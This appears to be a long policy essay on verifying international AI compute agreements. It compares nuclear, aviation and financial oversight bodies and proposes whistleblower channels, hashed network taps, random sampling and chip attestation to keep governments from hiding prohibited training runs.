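The critic also recalls that some local governments under-reported air pollution emissions until inspectors from Beijing bypassed them. This agrees with the research on Chinese air monitors, but sending inspectors from Beijing would not help if Beijing itself wanted to hide a training run.

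The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because China has no need to conceal a weapons programme from IAEA inspectors. It is one of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, so IAEA safeguards there cover only facilities China has chosen to offer. China also has good reason to want safe reactors, since an accident would harm its own people first. Iraq and South Korea are closer to the AI case, because both had promised not to do the work they failed to declare, and IAEA inspections did not stop either of them.

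Competence probably can't replace independence either. A skilled regulator is better at catching a deceptive laboratory, but also better at concealing something if the government tells it to. The Moscow doping cover-up, for example, depended on the expertise of the laboratory's director. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from outside verification. Outside verifiers need access to buildings and records that the host government controls, unless a data centre is large enough for satellites to see.

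Finally, the critic worried that China's incentives would change as it learned to make its own advanced chips. A country that blocks an inspection risks losing its chip supply only if it depends on foreign chips. The United States, which designs most of the world's leading AI chips, is already much harder to threaten in this way.

#### The same argument applied to the United States

The critic contrasted China with democracies, where the separation of powers allows regulators to enforce rules that the government or business opposes. BIS is a poor example of such a regulator, as its stalled listings suggest. The American advantage over China comes mostly from rival departments, the press and Congress.

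These outside checks were slow, and they had political support because many people in Washington wanted tougher controls on China. But a treaty would require an American agency to report violations by American laboratories. Members of Congress who attack leniency towards Chinese buyers might be much less eager to expose a secret US project that they believed was keeping the country ahead. Journalists and former officials would also find the project harder to reveal if it were classified.

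The argument about local officials also applies outside China. Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the newly approved data centres, has an interest in keeping its investors, and American states also compete for such projects. A treaty that placed extra inspections only on China would therefore leave similar risks unchecked in other countries and give Beijing a fair reason to refuse to sign.

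## Safeguards that change who inspects and who decides

A government can weaken a compute-monitoring agency through appointments, budgets, access to sites, approval of cases and control over what the agency publishes. Institutional safeguards give one or more of these powers to someone else, such as a foreign inspector, a protected commissioner or a rival department. Nuclear inspection has the longest record of this. Since the 1970s, outsiders have checked most governments' accounts of their nuclear material.

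### Outside checks on a state's own accounts

The standard terms appear in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for agreements with countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Each state's accounts work like a warehouse inventory:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − stock counted at the end

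Suppose a data centre begins the year with 4,000 H100s, receives 500 and ships out 300, so it should have 4,200. If inspectors count 3,600, then 600 are unaccounted for. The IAEA has to state the equivalent figure for nuclear material in each accounting area, with its margin of error. A national official can call a gap "unresolved" and leave it there, but would find it harder to hide a figure that an outside body must calculate every time.

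Under the agreement, a national government shares with the IAEA some of the powers it would otherwise hold alone.

| Power | What the IAEA can do | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing inspectors | Propose its own officials | The right to reject any of them |
| Access | Make routine visits with 24 hours' or a week's notice, and some without notice | Routine access only to agreed "strategic points"; escorts for inspectors |
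| Measurement | Measure material itself, watch sampling and obtain duplicate samples | The basic accounts and much of the sampling |
| Extra inspections | Ask for a special inspection if the state's information is inadequate | Wider access normally needs its agreement |
| Publication | Report to the IAEA's board, which represents member states | Confidentiality for most of the details |

These reserved powers have mattered in practice. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. Repeated refusals can go to the board, but an inspectorate may lose years of expertise in the meantime. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The board took the matter to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors still did not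 get access to the sites.

The agreement also limits how much routine inspection a plant can receive. For plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly maximum is 30 × √E inspector-days, where E is the amount of material in a weighted unit called effective kilograms. Four plants with 400 effective kilograms each can receive up to 600 inspector-days apiece, or 2,400 in total, while one plant with 1,600 can receive only 1,200. If a compute treaty copied this formula, a country could halve its maximum inspector-days by moving the same chips from four equal sites into one. Some reduction makes sense because one large site is easier to inspect, but the drafters would need to check that the reduction was not too large.

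Under a lesser-known safeguards clause, the IAEA decides how often to inspect partly by considering whether the people who run a plant are functionally independent of the people who keep the state's nuclear material accounts. A state that separates the two may therefore face fewer inspections. A compute treaty could likewise allow fewer inspections for a country whose chip registry doesn't belong to the ministry that promotes data centres.

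Another clause that would be dangerous to copy lets a state withdraw nuclear material from IAEA safeguards for a military use it hasn't promised to avoid, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must tell the IAEA the material's total quantity and composition, but the IAEA learns nothing classified about the activity. Brazil, which is building a nuclear-powered submarine, has opened talks with the IAEA about arrangements for its fuel. A similar exemption for military chips would let a government move a prohibited training run into a defence programme, where inspectors could know how many chips there were but not what they computed.

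### The dispute over Euratom

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, began in 1958 as the nuclear body of six Western European countries. The United States allowed Euratom to inspect its own members' use of American nuclear fuel. Sterling Cole, the first head of the IAEA, expected other regions to demand the same privilege, so he fought the decision but lost.

The dispute returned when governments negotiated the NPT in the 1960s. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb and did not trust West Germany's allies to look for one. According to the Wilson Center, Soviet negotiators in April 1967 still wanted the treaty's inspection article to mention only the IAEA. West Germany and Italy objected to IAEA inspectors, some of whom might be Soviet citizens.

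George Bunn, one of the American negotiators, describes the compromise in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006). An official in Washington compared Euratom's inspectors to a company's bookkeepers, who would do most of the work, and the IAEA's to outside accountants, who would check periodically whether that work was adequate. The Euratom countries did not accept the idea at first, and a 1966 US draft left out inspections altogether.

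Bunn and his Soviet counterparts then worked out a text that neither side had authority to accept. Each side reported it to its own government as the other's draft. The final version let countries make safeguards agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", so Euratom could take part without being named.

Euratom's members signed the NPT but delayed ratifying it until they had helped negotiate the IAEA's standard terms, which gave them bargaining power over their future inspectors. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, explains that governments with large nuclear industries wanted to minimise human inspections to reduce industrial espionage. They also secured limits that confined inspectors to declared plants and, in normal operations, to a few agreed points inside them. Iraq later exploited the restriction to declared plants. A compute treaty would face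 the same pressure, because the countries with the most data centres have the most to protect and the treaty would be worth little without them.

Under a 1973 agreement, the IAEA and Euratom both inspect Euratom members that have no nuclear weapons, so those members can no longer decide among themselves whether one of them has broken the rules. The weakness is that the IAEA may inspect less as it comes to trust Euratom. Fischer reports that a partnership agreed in 1992 cut IAEA inspections in these countries by nearly 25%. This saved money, but each inspection the IAEA gives up makes it more dependent on Euratom's honesty.

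Fischer also notes that Euratom's charter, unlike the others he describes, doesn't ban diverting material to nuclear weapons. An honest Euratom inspector applying only that charter could therefore approve something that the NPT forbids. Similarly, if the European Union inspected data centres under its AI Act, treaty partners would learn little from a clean result unless the act and the treaty set the same limits.

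### Two rivals inspect each other

In 1991, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency to account for nuclear material in both countries. Both had run nuclear programmes outside full IAEA safeguards, and each had worried about the other's. Under the arrangement, each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

A government that wants to hide something can't order the visiting inspectors to ignore it, because they answer to the neighbour it would be deceiving. But this arrangement depends on rivalry, since two governments that both wanted to hide similar work could agree to overlook each other's. The IAEA provides a check on this because, as Fischer notes, it and the joint agency can each verify compliance independently.

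The joint agency has lasted for more than three decades, but it did not settle every dispute with outside inspectors. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors fully see its centrifuges at the Resende enrichment plant, citing commercial secrets, before the two sides compromised. Neither Argentina nor Brazil has adopted the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access.

The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres as Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear plants. They have more reason than Argentina and Brazil to stay suspicious, which would make collusion less likely, but they also have far more reason to spy. Argentina and Brazil had become much friendlier by the time they opened their plants, so their experience may show only what two governments can do after a rivalry has eased.

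### Undeclared sites and the samples from Parchin

The discovery of Iraq's secret bomb programme showed that checks on declared material were not enough. The IAEA could take some of the necessary steps under its existing agreements but needed additional legal authority for the rest, so its board approved the model Additional Protocol in May 1997. The protocol takes away part of a government's power to decide where inspectors look. Because it is voluntary, a government can stop applying it, as Iran did in February 2021.

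In 2015, the IAEA wanted swab samples from Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected earlier work on explosives for a nuclear weapon. Iranian staff took the samples without IAEA inspectors beside them. The IAEA said it had monitored the process and could confirm that the samples were authentic, and its own laboratories analysed them. Critics in the US Congress complained that Iran was inspecting itself.

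The standard agreement lets inspectors observe the sampling, check that it is representative and obtain duplicates, but it doesn't require them to take every sample themselves. Having Iranians take the swabs was therefore less unusual than the critics implied, provided the IAEA chose the places and could see what happened. Watching remotely is a weaker check than being in the room, where an inspector can notice a freshly painted wall and ask for a sample from behind it.

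Delay probably did more harm than the sampling method. Satellite images showed extensive construction at Parchin from early 2012, more than three years before anyone took the samples. In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA said this work had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. It found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove that Iran had used nuclear material, but it rejected Iran's explanation of the building's purpose. Two weeks later its board closed the investigation. Chips are much easier to remove than traces of uranium, so inspectors' right to take perfect readings from a data centre would be of little use if they had to wait even a few weeks.

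### Legal independence at home

Foreign inspectors will never visit most data centres, so much depends on whether a national regulator can resist its own government. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires an "effective separation" between a country's nuclear regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy. Japan joined long before the Fukushima accident, while its regulator was still part of the economy ministry. The convention has no penalties and relies on national reports, which the member countries review together. Japan was therefore able to describe its arrangement as separation, though its own parliamentary inquiry later condemned it.

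Japan created the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with the consent of both houses of parliament. The law restricts the grounds for dismissing them during their five-year terms, but a government can still wait for a term to end and choose somebody more agreeable.

The new authority has sometimes been strict. In 2021 it barred TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima plant, from running its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures, and it didn't lift the ban until the end of 2023. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. Both decisions cost the operators a great deal and went against the government's wish to restart reactors.

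But a government that can't dismiss a regulator can still narrow its role. In 2023 the government moved the rule limiting how long reactors may operate into a law that the economy ministry administers. Four of the authority's five commissioners accepted the change, and the fifth, a geologist, voted against it. The authority kept its power to judge whether an ageing reactor is safe, so the change may do no harm. The equivalent for compute would be a trade ministry setting the threshold above which a protected regulator could inspect.

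#### The US Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026

American law now makes this kind of protection very hard to provide. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. A statute allowed the president to remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two of them without alleging any of these grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

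The court ruled 6–3 that the protection was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove the people who use it for him. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that courts had relied on until then. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* explains that courts at first applied that precedent broadly to multi-member boards.

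The ruling changes little for BIS, whose leaders never had protection from dismissal. But it rules out the most obvious reform, moving chip controls from the Commerce Department to an independent commission, because a president could dismiss the commission's members for opening an unwelcome case.

On the same day, the court let a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep her post while she challenged her dismissal. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026), the majority of five held that grounds for removal must imply unfitness for the job, not a wish for a more congenial replacement. The governor was also entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. But the exception depends on a tradition of independent central banking dating to the country's early years, and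 no chip regulator could claim a similar one.

An auditor that inspected chip records and reported to Congress, with no authority to make rules or punish anyone, might have a better chance than a full regulator of keeping its director's protection from removal by the president. The U.S. Supreme Court said that not every office created by Congress comes with executive power, and it did not define where that power begins. The auditor would probably need the owners' consent or another agency's legal powers to enter a building, and that agency would answer to the president. According to Paul, Weiss, the court also left open what happens to more junior officials and to civil-service protections, so an inspector's job security may matter as much as her director's.

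The majority made a serious argument against independence, which is that agencies free of presidential oversight often become more subservient to Congress. In the Megaspeed affair, that subservience might have produced stricter enforcement, because many members of Congress wanted it. In another year, members with data centres in their districts might want looser enforcement. Voters can at least blame a president for what the agencies do, but only if they find out about it.

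### Auditing the regulator

If a country can't or won't make its regulator independent, outsiders can test whether the regulator does its job. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation authorities, rather than individual airlines, since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, trained inspectors and working procedures for licensing airlines and resolving safety problems. ICAO publishes serious unresolved concerns.

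A public warning can lead a government to fix its own regulator. In 2015, ICAO publicly warned that Thailand had not properly checked its airlines before certifying them, and Japan and South Korea then stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new authority and required the airlines to be certified again. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. The loss of business gave Thailand's airlines and government a reason to fix the problem, so no foreign official needed the power to overrule a Thai minister.

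Audits are much worse at detecting when a well-run agency is too close to industry. The United States scored well in its ICAO audit, yet its aviation authority later let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An IAEA review team visited Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007 and judged it effectively independent of the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Fukushima accident happened four years later. Auditors can easily confirm that an agency has an inspection procedure. To learn whether the agency spares a favoured company, they would have to reopen closed files and repeat some inspections, as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

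The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, goes further in judging results. Teams of officials from other countries assess both a country's laws and whether those laws work in practice. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list". *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Finance ministers are therefore unlikely to ignore a listing, even if they would ignore a critical report.

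The officials who assess and list other countries represent governments with interests of their own. In 2021 India's foreign minister reportedly boasted that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan, its rival, on FATF's grey list. The United States failed FATF's standard on identifying the true owners of companies in 2016 but stayed off the list. FATF considers a country's whole record, and the United States scored well in other areas, so this doesn't prove favouritism, but it does suggest that peer pressure works best on countries that depend on the others for money or trade.

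#### Certifying whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation, modelled on aviation and money-laundering controls, that would certify countries' regulatory systems. Each country would license and inspect its own AI companies. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries and refuse to export AI chips and other specialised inputs to those countries.

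Under this plan, a government could still appoint a weak regulator, but it would no longer be the only judge of whether the regulator was good enough. Its AI companies would also want an honest regulator, because they could lose their chips and foreign customers if the certificate were withdrawn. This improves on the usual situation, where a lenient regulator helps the companies it oversees.

Like the threat to cut off chips after a blocked inspection, this threat is weakest against the United States and, in time, China. Few countries could do without American goods either. The certifying body might also hesitate to impose a penalty as severe as the loss of a whole country's chip supply, and so keep granting extensions. Smaller, escalating penalties, such as extra inspections or a cap on new chip imports, would be easier to use. Because the plan covers only civilian AI, a government could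 also keep its certificate while moving a dangerous project into a military laboratory.

### Dividing power among several bodies

Governments can also make their own agencies check each other. If they vote on cases, the right voting rule depends on what the vote is for. Suppose five departments each judge a case, and each dismisses a real violation 20% of the time and believes a baseless accusation 5% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

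| Rule | Real violations dismissed | Baseless accusations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One department decides | 20% | 5% |
| Majority of five | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Any one of five is enough | 0.03% | 22.6% |

Letting any one department start an inspection makes sense because an unnecessary inspection does limited harm. A majority vote is better for a penalty, which can ruin an innocent company. Neither rule helps if one department controls the next step, as Commerce does when it publishes additions to the Entity List. If the decision took effect automatically after, say, 30 days, that department could delay it only by persuading the others to vote again.

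A majority vote offers much less protection if the president can tell all five departments to drop a case, because the vote divides power only among ministers whom the president appoints. Several checks under one superior have the same weakness.

Power can also be divided by type of work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes writing the rules, enforcing them and verifying afterwards that people complied. It compares these to tax codes, payroll deductions and tax audits. Giving each job to a different body would stop one superior from raising a threshold, closing a case and then approving the record of both.

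Al Ramiah and colleagues also want regulators to be able to revise compute thresholds quickly, with advice from an expert panel. They suggest adjusting the threshold when a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. This could make it harder for a government to quietly raise the limit for a favoured laboratory. If the tests and the formula were public, an official who changed the threshold without such a result would have to explain why.

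Legislatures and inspectors general provide checks inside a government but outside the agency's chain of command. A legislature can demand documents and hear witnesses in public, as Japan's did after Fukushima, though a governing party with a majority may not want to. US inspectors general audit departments from within and report to both the department's head and Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. That September a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but did not reinstate those who had sued, partly because Trump could dismiss them again with proper notice. The notice rule gives Congress time to object, but this helps only if enough members are willing to.

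Private auditors can also be a safeguard when the monitored company neither picks nor pays them, as in the Gujarat experiment. A compute regime could collect a fee for each registered chip, pay auditors from a common fund and assign them to data centres by lot. But if the national government ran both the fund and the lottery, it would gain the influence over the auditors that the operator had lost, so under a treaty the international body would have to run them.

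### Who would run the inspectorates in AI treaty proposals

The treaty proposals of 2025 and 2026 borrow heavily from these models but differ in how much power they leave with each government. A 2026 essay in the security magazine War on the Rocks proposes that the United States and China agree to declare and monitor large training runs. The aim would be to warn each country of the other's progress without capping it.

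| Proposal | Who would inspect | Who would control or pay the inspectors | How one government could interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | A technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors approving large training runs | A council, initially the United States and China, which would appoint the head and adopt the budget | Block a challenge inspection or veto a technical decision |
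| Treaty recommended by Scholefield and colleagues | A network of AI safety institutes | Mainly national governments, if existing institutes took part | Cut its own institute's budget or replace its head |
| US–China case in War on the Rocks | A technical secretariat, using records that companies must keep under national law | The two governments jointly | Delay access or fail to enforce its own law on records |

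The third column deserves more attention than treaty designers usually give it. An inspectorate with strong powers of entry can still fail if either government can hold up its budget each year. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, the IAEA pays for the additional measurements and samples its inspectors request, so an inspected state cannot avoid an awkward test by refusing to fund it. A compute treaty could build on this small precedent by fixing contributions several years in advance and continuing the previous budget if the council fails to agree on a new one.

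One government can capture a national institute, but it can't stop other countries' institutes from working. It would be hard for one government to corrupt a whole joint council, but easy to paralyse it. An inspectorate would avoid much of this paralysis if its staff could start a visit on their own authority unless a large majority of members voted to stop them. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires a three-quarters majority of its executive council to stop a challenge inspection. No member has ever requested such an inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a powerful country.

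### Objections to outside control

#### Espionage

Inspectors who see enough to verify a training run may also learn how a laboratory trains its models or which data centres serve the military. According to War on the Rocks, in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections could reassure the two sides, but they could also be used for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

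Even a short record of when chips were busy could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if somebody combined it with electricity data, job advertisements and satellite images. Better AI tools would make the trade-off harder because they would extract more from such records, including those collected years earlier. Improvements in detection therefore give governments a new reason to refuse inspections.

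The essay proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected country can verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, though it acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre, verified by both sides, that can run privacy-preserving computations. Each government could check the other's claims there without seeing the underlying secrets or having to trust a building that the other alone controlled. Such a data centre would take years to build, and the first agreements would probably have to rely on chip counts and in-person visits.

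Governments can also use the risk of espionage as an excuse to limit inspections. A government that wants to hide a violation will ask for the same escorts, advance notice and restricted areas as one that wants to protect a laboratory's secrets. The two may differ in whether they offer another way to prove compliance, since a government with only secrets to protect has a reason to do so.

#### Sovereignty and unequal obligations

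Many governments object mainly to being inspected when others are not, though some object to foreign inspection in principle. The Soviet Union was willing to open its allies' nuclear plants to the IAEA if West Germany accepted inspections too, according to the IAEA Bulletin. It refused inspections of its own plants. West Germany and Japan complained that their industries would have to admit inspectors while industries in nuclear-armed countries would not. India rejected the NPT as discriminatory and built a bomb.

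A small study of 128 arms-control agreements, done at an AI safety hackathon, offers preliminary evidence on this imbalance. It coded each agreement for access (the authority to inspect), burden (the duties to report and comply) and recourse (the power to challenge a finding). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both. Agreements between two countries tended to have stronger inspections and heavier duties than agreements among many countries, which had more consultation.

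The work has not been peer reviewed, and it counts what treaties provide for, not what countries do, so it can't show whom a clause affects in practice. For example, the NPT looks fairly mild based on its coded provisions, although it places nearly all of the inspection burden on countries without nuclear weapons. The pattern also has an innocent explanation, since governments may insist on precise duties and rely on ordinary diplomacy to settle disputes.

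Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state can take part when the board discusses a question about the agreement, and can ask for consultations if inspections seem too concentrated on particular plants. It can also take most disputes to arbitration, but not the board's most serious decision, a finding that the IAEA is unable to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. A government hiding a violation would gain most from a long appeal, which is a reason for the exclusion, though it seems harsh. A fairer rule for compute monitoring would allow an appeal on condition that inspectors got access and could seal the disputed chips while the case continued.

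#### Great-power vetoes

Even if inspectors report honestly, their findings may bring no response. The IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain can each veto a response, including one against themselves or an ally. Under most plans for monitoring AI, the largest laboratories to inspect would be in at least two of these countries.

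A treaty can let members respond to a great power's violation without a joint decision, which matters because no voting rule can force a great power to obey. The treaty could require inspectors to give their findings to every member within a fixed time. After an adverse finding, it could entitle each member to withhold chips, suspend its own treaty duties or resume its own restricted work. A veto would then block collective punishment, but not the sharing of findings or each country's separate response. However, one mistaken finding could make several countries abandon the treaty at once, so the inspectors' evidence would have to be good and the first responses easy to reverse.

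#### Capture of the international body

An international inspectorate can also be captured, because it has a head to appoint, a budget to approve and members with unequal power. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, accusing him of mismanagement. Bustani said that the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the organisation, which would have sent inspectors there while it was considering an invasion. The United States paid about 22% of the organisation's budget. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions.

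An international administrative tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful and awarded Bustani compensation, but he did not return. The ruling didn't settle why the United States had wanted him out, and the complaints about his management may have been sincere. The tribunal found that letting members dismiss the head of an international organisation at their discretion would endanger the organisation's independence. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would let its council recall the head of the technical body. A single long term, with removal only for proven misconduct after a hearing, would give that person less to fear from either government and no reason to seek reappointment.

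## Safeguards that make evidence harder to suppress

A government that refuses to give up control of its compute-monitoring agency may still agree to share the evidence. The agency would keep its staff and powers, but people outside it would hold copies of its evidence or be able to collect their own. The agency could still ignore a violation, but it could not easily pretend that nobody had found one.

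### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what an agency or a laboratory wants to hide. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) defines a whistleblower programme as a central office that receives and investigates tips and offers incentives such as money or protection.

Large AI projects involve many potential whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres. If 300 people knew about a violation and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 95%. A government that limited the secret to 20 people would reduce that chance to 18%, and could reduce it further by choosing loyal people.

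Rewards can encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported the misuse of customers' money at the investment firm Merrill Lynch received $83 million after their reports led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) cite this case in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* and recommend similar rewards for AI whistleblowers, along with anonymous reporting channels, legal support, job protection and protection across borders.

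In the Merrill Lynch case, the whistleblowers accused a company, and the government had no reason to silence them. Someone who accuses her own ministry of hiding chips would be reporting to the same government, which might charge her with revealing state secrets. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would therefore cancel any non-disclosure agreement that limits protected reports. Member states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them travel documents and arrange safe transit. Refuge abroad helps only people who manage to leave, but it can matter a great deal, as it did when the Moscow laboratory's director described the doping scheme from the United States.

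#### When the state blocks the message

A government may also stop a report before it reaches anyone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that ordinary tools for secure internet communication do not protect people who are under video surveillance or whose computers have been tampered with. It instead proposes requiring the inspected country to send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that foreign inspectors secure, perhaps an office near the employees' workplace. All visits would last the same amount of time, so nobody outside could tell who had talked.

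An employee could help even if she knew of no violation. She would use a screen that neither side's representatives could see to read her country's declarations about her own work, and then tell the inspectors whether the declarations were accurate. The proposal is mainly about people in the AI industry, but it would also suit a national agency's inspectors. For example, the inspector at the imagined data centre would know that the operator had picked the 20 chips she counted, even though she might not know that 600 were missing.

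Inspectors could not practically visit every employee of a company such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has about 100,000, so they would have to concentrate on the most relevant people. The inspected country could send the wrong people, but inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, and any impostor could reveal the deception. The inspected country would worry that inspectors might use the visits to learn trade secrets. The two sides could agree on the permitted questions in advance, and employees could tell their employer if an inspector went beyond them.

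These measures would work badly against a small, loyal group that shared its knowledge with nobody. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that everyone in such a group might lie successfully, and that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs. Rewards could also attract false accusations, which is a reason to pay only after someone has independently confirmed the report.

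### Shared records of what the chips did

Two governments can also use hashes to share a record without revealing its contents. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a digital file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the code. A data centre that hands over a hash today therefore cannot quietly replace the file next year.

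*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft published to attract criticism, describes how two rival states might use hashes to monitor AI chips. It makes the worst-case assumption that a government and all its domestic companies are colluding to hide violations, so it places no special trust in the national agency. The system would work as follows:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the cables between a group of chips and the outside world, and calculate hashes of it.
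2. The hashes leave the building through an optical fibre that splits in two. The inspected country and the foreign verifier receive the same hashes, and both store them.
3. The inspected country recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the taps have sent nothing else. It keeps the traffic and may also list what each part of it was.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
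5. The inspected country loads this data into computers in its own facility that have no connection to the internet. Each side's trusted equipment checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and tests whether the rules allowed it.
6. If the two sides' equipment agrees, both governments receive the result. It contains very little beyond whether there was a problem and which hashes it concerns.

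The inspected country fails the check if the data is missing or doesn't match its hash. An investigation begins if the rerun gives a different output or the two sides' equipment gives conflicting results.

#### Why the sample has to be random

The verifier can rerun only a small share of the work, so the choice of sample matters as much as it does in a physical inspection. Suppose a laboratory's records for one month consist of 1,000 segments, ten of which contain a prohibited training run. If the verifier picks 50 segments at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 40%. If both do the same every month, the chance of catching the laboratory within six months is about 95%. An official who chose the samples and knew which segments to avoid could reduce both figures to zero.

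Governments can take the choice of what to check away from officials. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking AI training, selects the sample using a public random number that becomes available only after the company has committed its records. The company therefore cannot know in advance which segments to clean up, and the agency cannot steer the sample away from segments that would reveal a violation. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use digital coin flips for some random choices in their network-tap design, so that neither side has to trust the other's random numbers.

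#### Whose equipment reruns the work

Some proposals, including the one by Harack and colleagues, involve rerunning the work in a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this "a tall order". Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing, a commercial technology for processing data without revealing it, is probably good enough for ordinary AI products. But he would not rely on it for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand the United States or China.

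The working draft avoids shared computers because nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Under its design, each government trusts only its own equipment. The parts both must inspect are optical components, such as fibre splitters, that contain no computer logic.

Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works. For example, rerunning an AI computation can give slightly different results because of rounding, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges that fairly simple methods can solve this for models that have already finished training. The working draft's target is a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, and ideally below 1%. Cankaya and colleagues expect that developing a demonstration device, which nobody has yet built, would cost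 about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would also miss chips outside the monitored buildings, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on chip use depend on what share of all chips is monitored.

### Attestation by the chips themselves

A chip can also produce evidence through attestation, a signed statement about its identity, location or work. Each modern AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key for signing these statements, and others can check the signature.

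To verify a chip's location, a server at a known place sends the chip a request and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out Shanghai. A slow reply proves little, since the network may have been busy. Even a fast reply can't show whether the chip is in Singapore or across the strait in Malaysia, or who is using it remotely.

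*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates software-based location checks as "near-term", meaning they need more engineering but no fundamental research. It cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), manufacturers could add these checks to their chips through a firmware update. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would make the US commerce secretary require location verification for exported advanced AI chips.

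Chips that can attest to what they compute are further away. The Nvidia H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that reliable metering inside the chip still needs research. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough chips have the feature. The secure areas inside chips at the time could attest to small jobs, but did not yet support work spread across many chips, such as large training runs. Cryptographic proof that a company trained a model as it claims also needs research.

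### One agency with every key

A technical system can still depend on a single institution. Four questions help to show whether it does.

| Method | Who makes the device? | Who holds the keys? | Who chooses the sample? | Who receives the alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower visits | No special device needed | Foreign inspectors control the building | The inspected country sends staff; inspectors check the list | Foreign inspectors |
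| Network taps and reruns | Each side provides equipment it trusts | Security doesn't rest on keys alone | The verifier, at random | Both governments |
| Location attestation | The chip manufacturer | The chip, with a key installed at the factory | Every chip can answer | Whoever runs the servers |
| Metering inside the chip | The chip manufacturer | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

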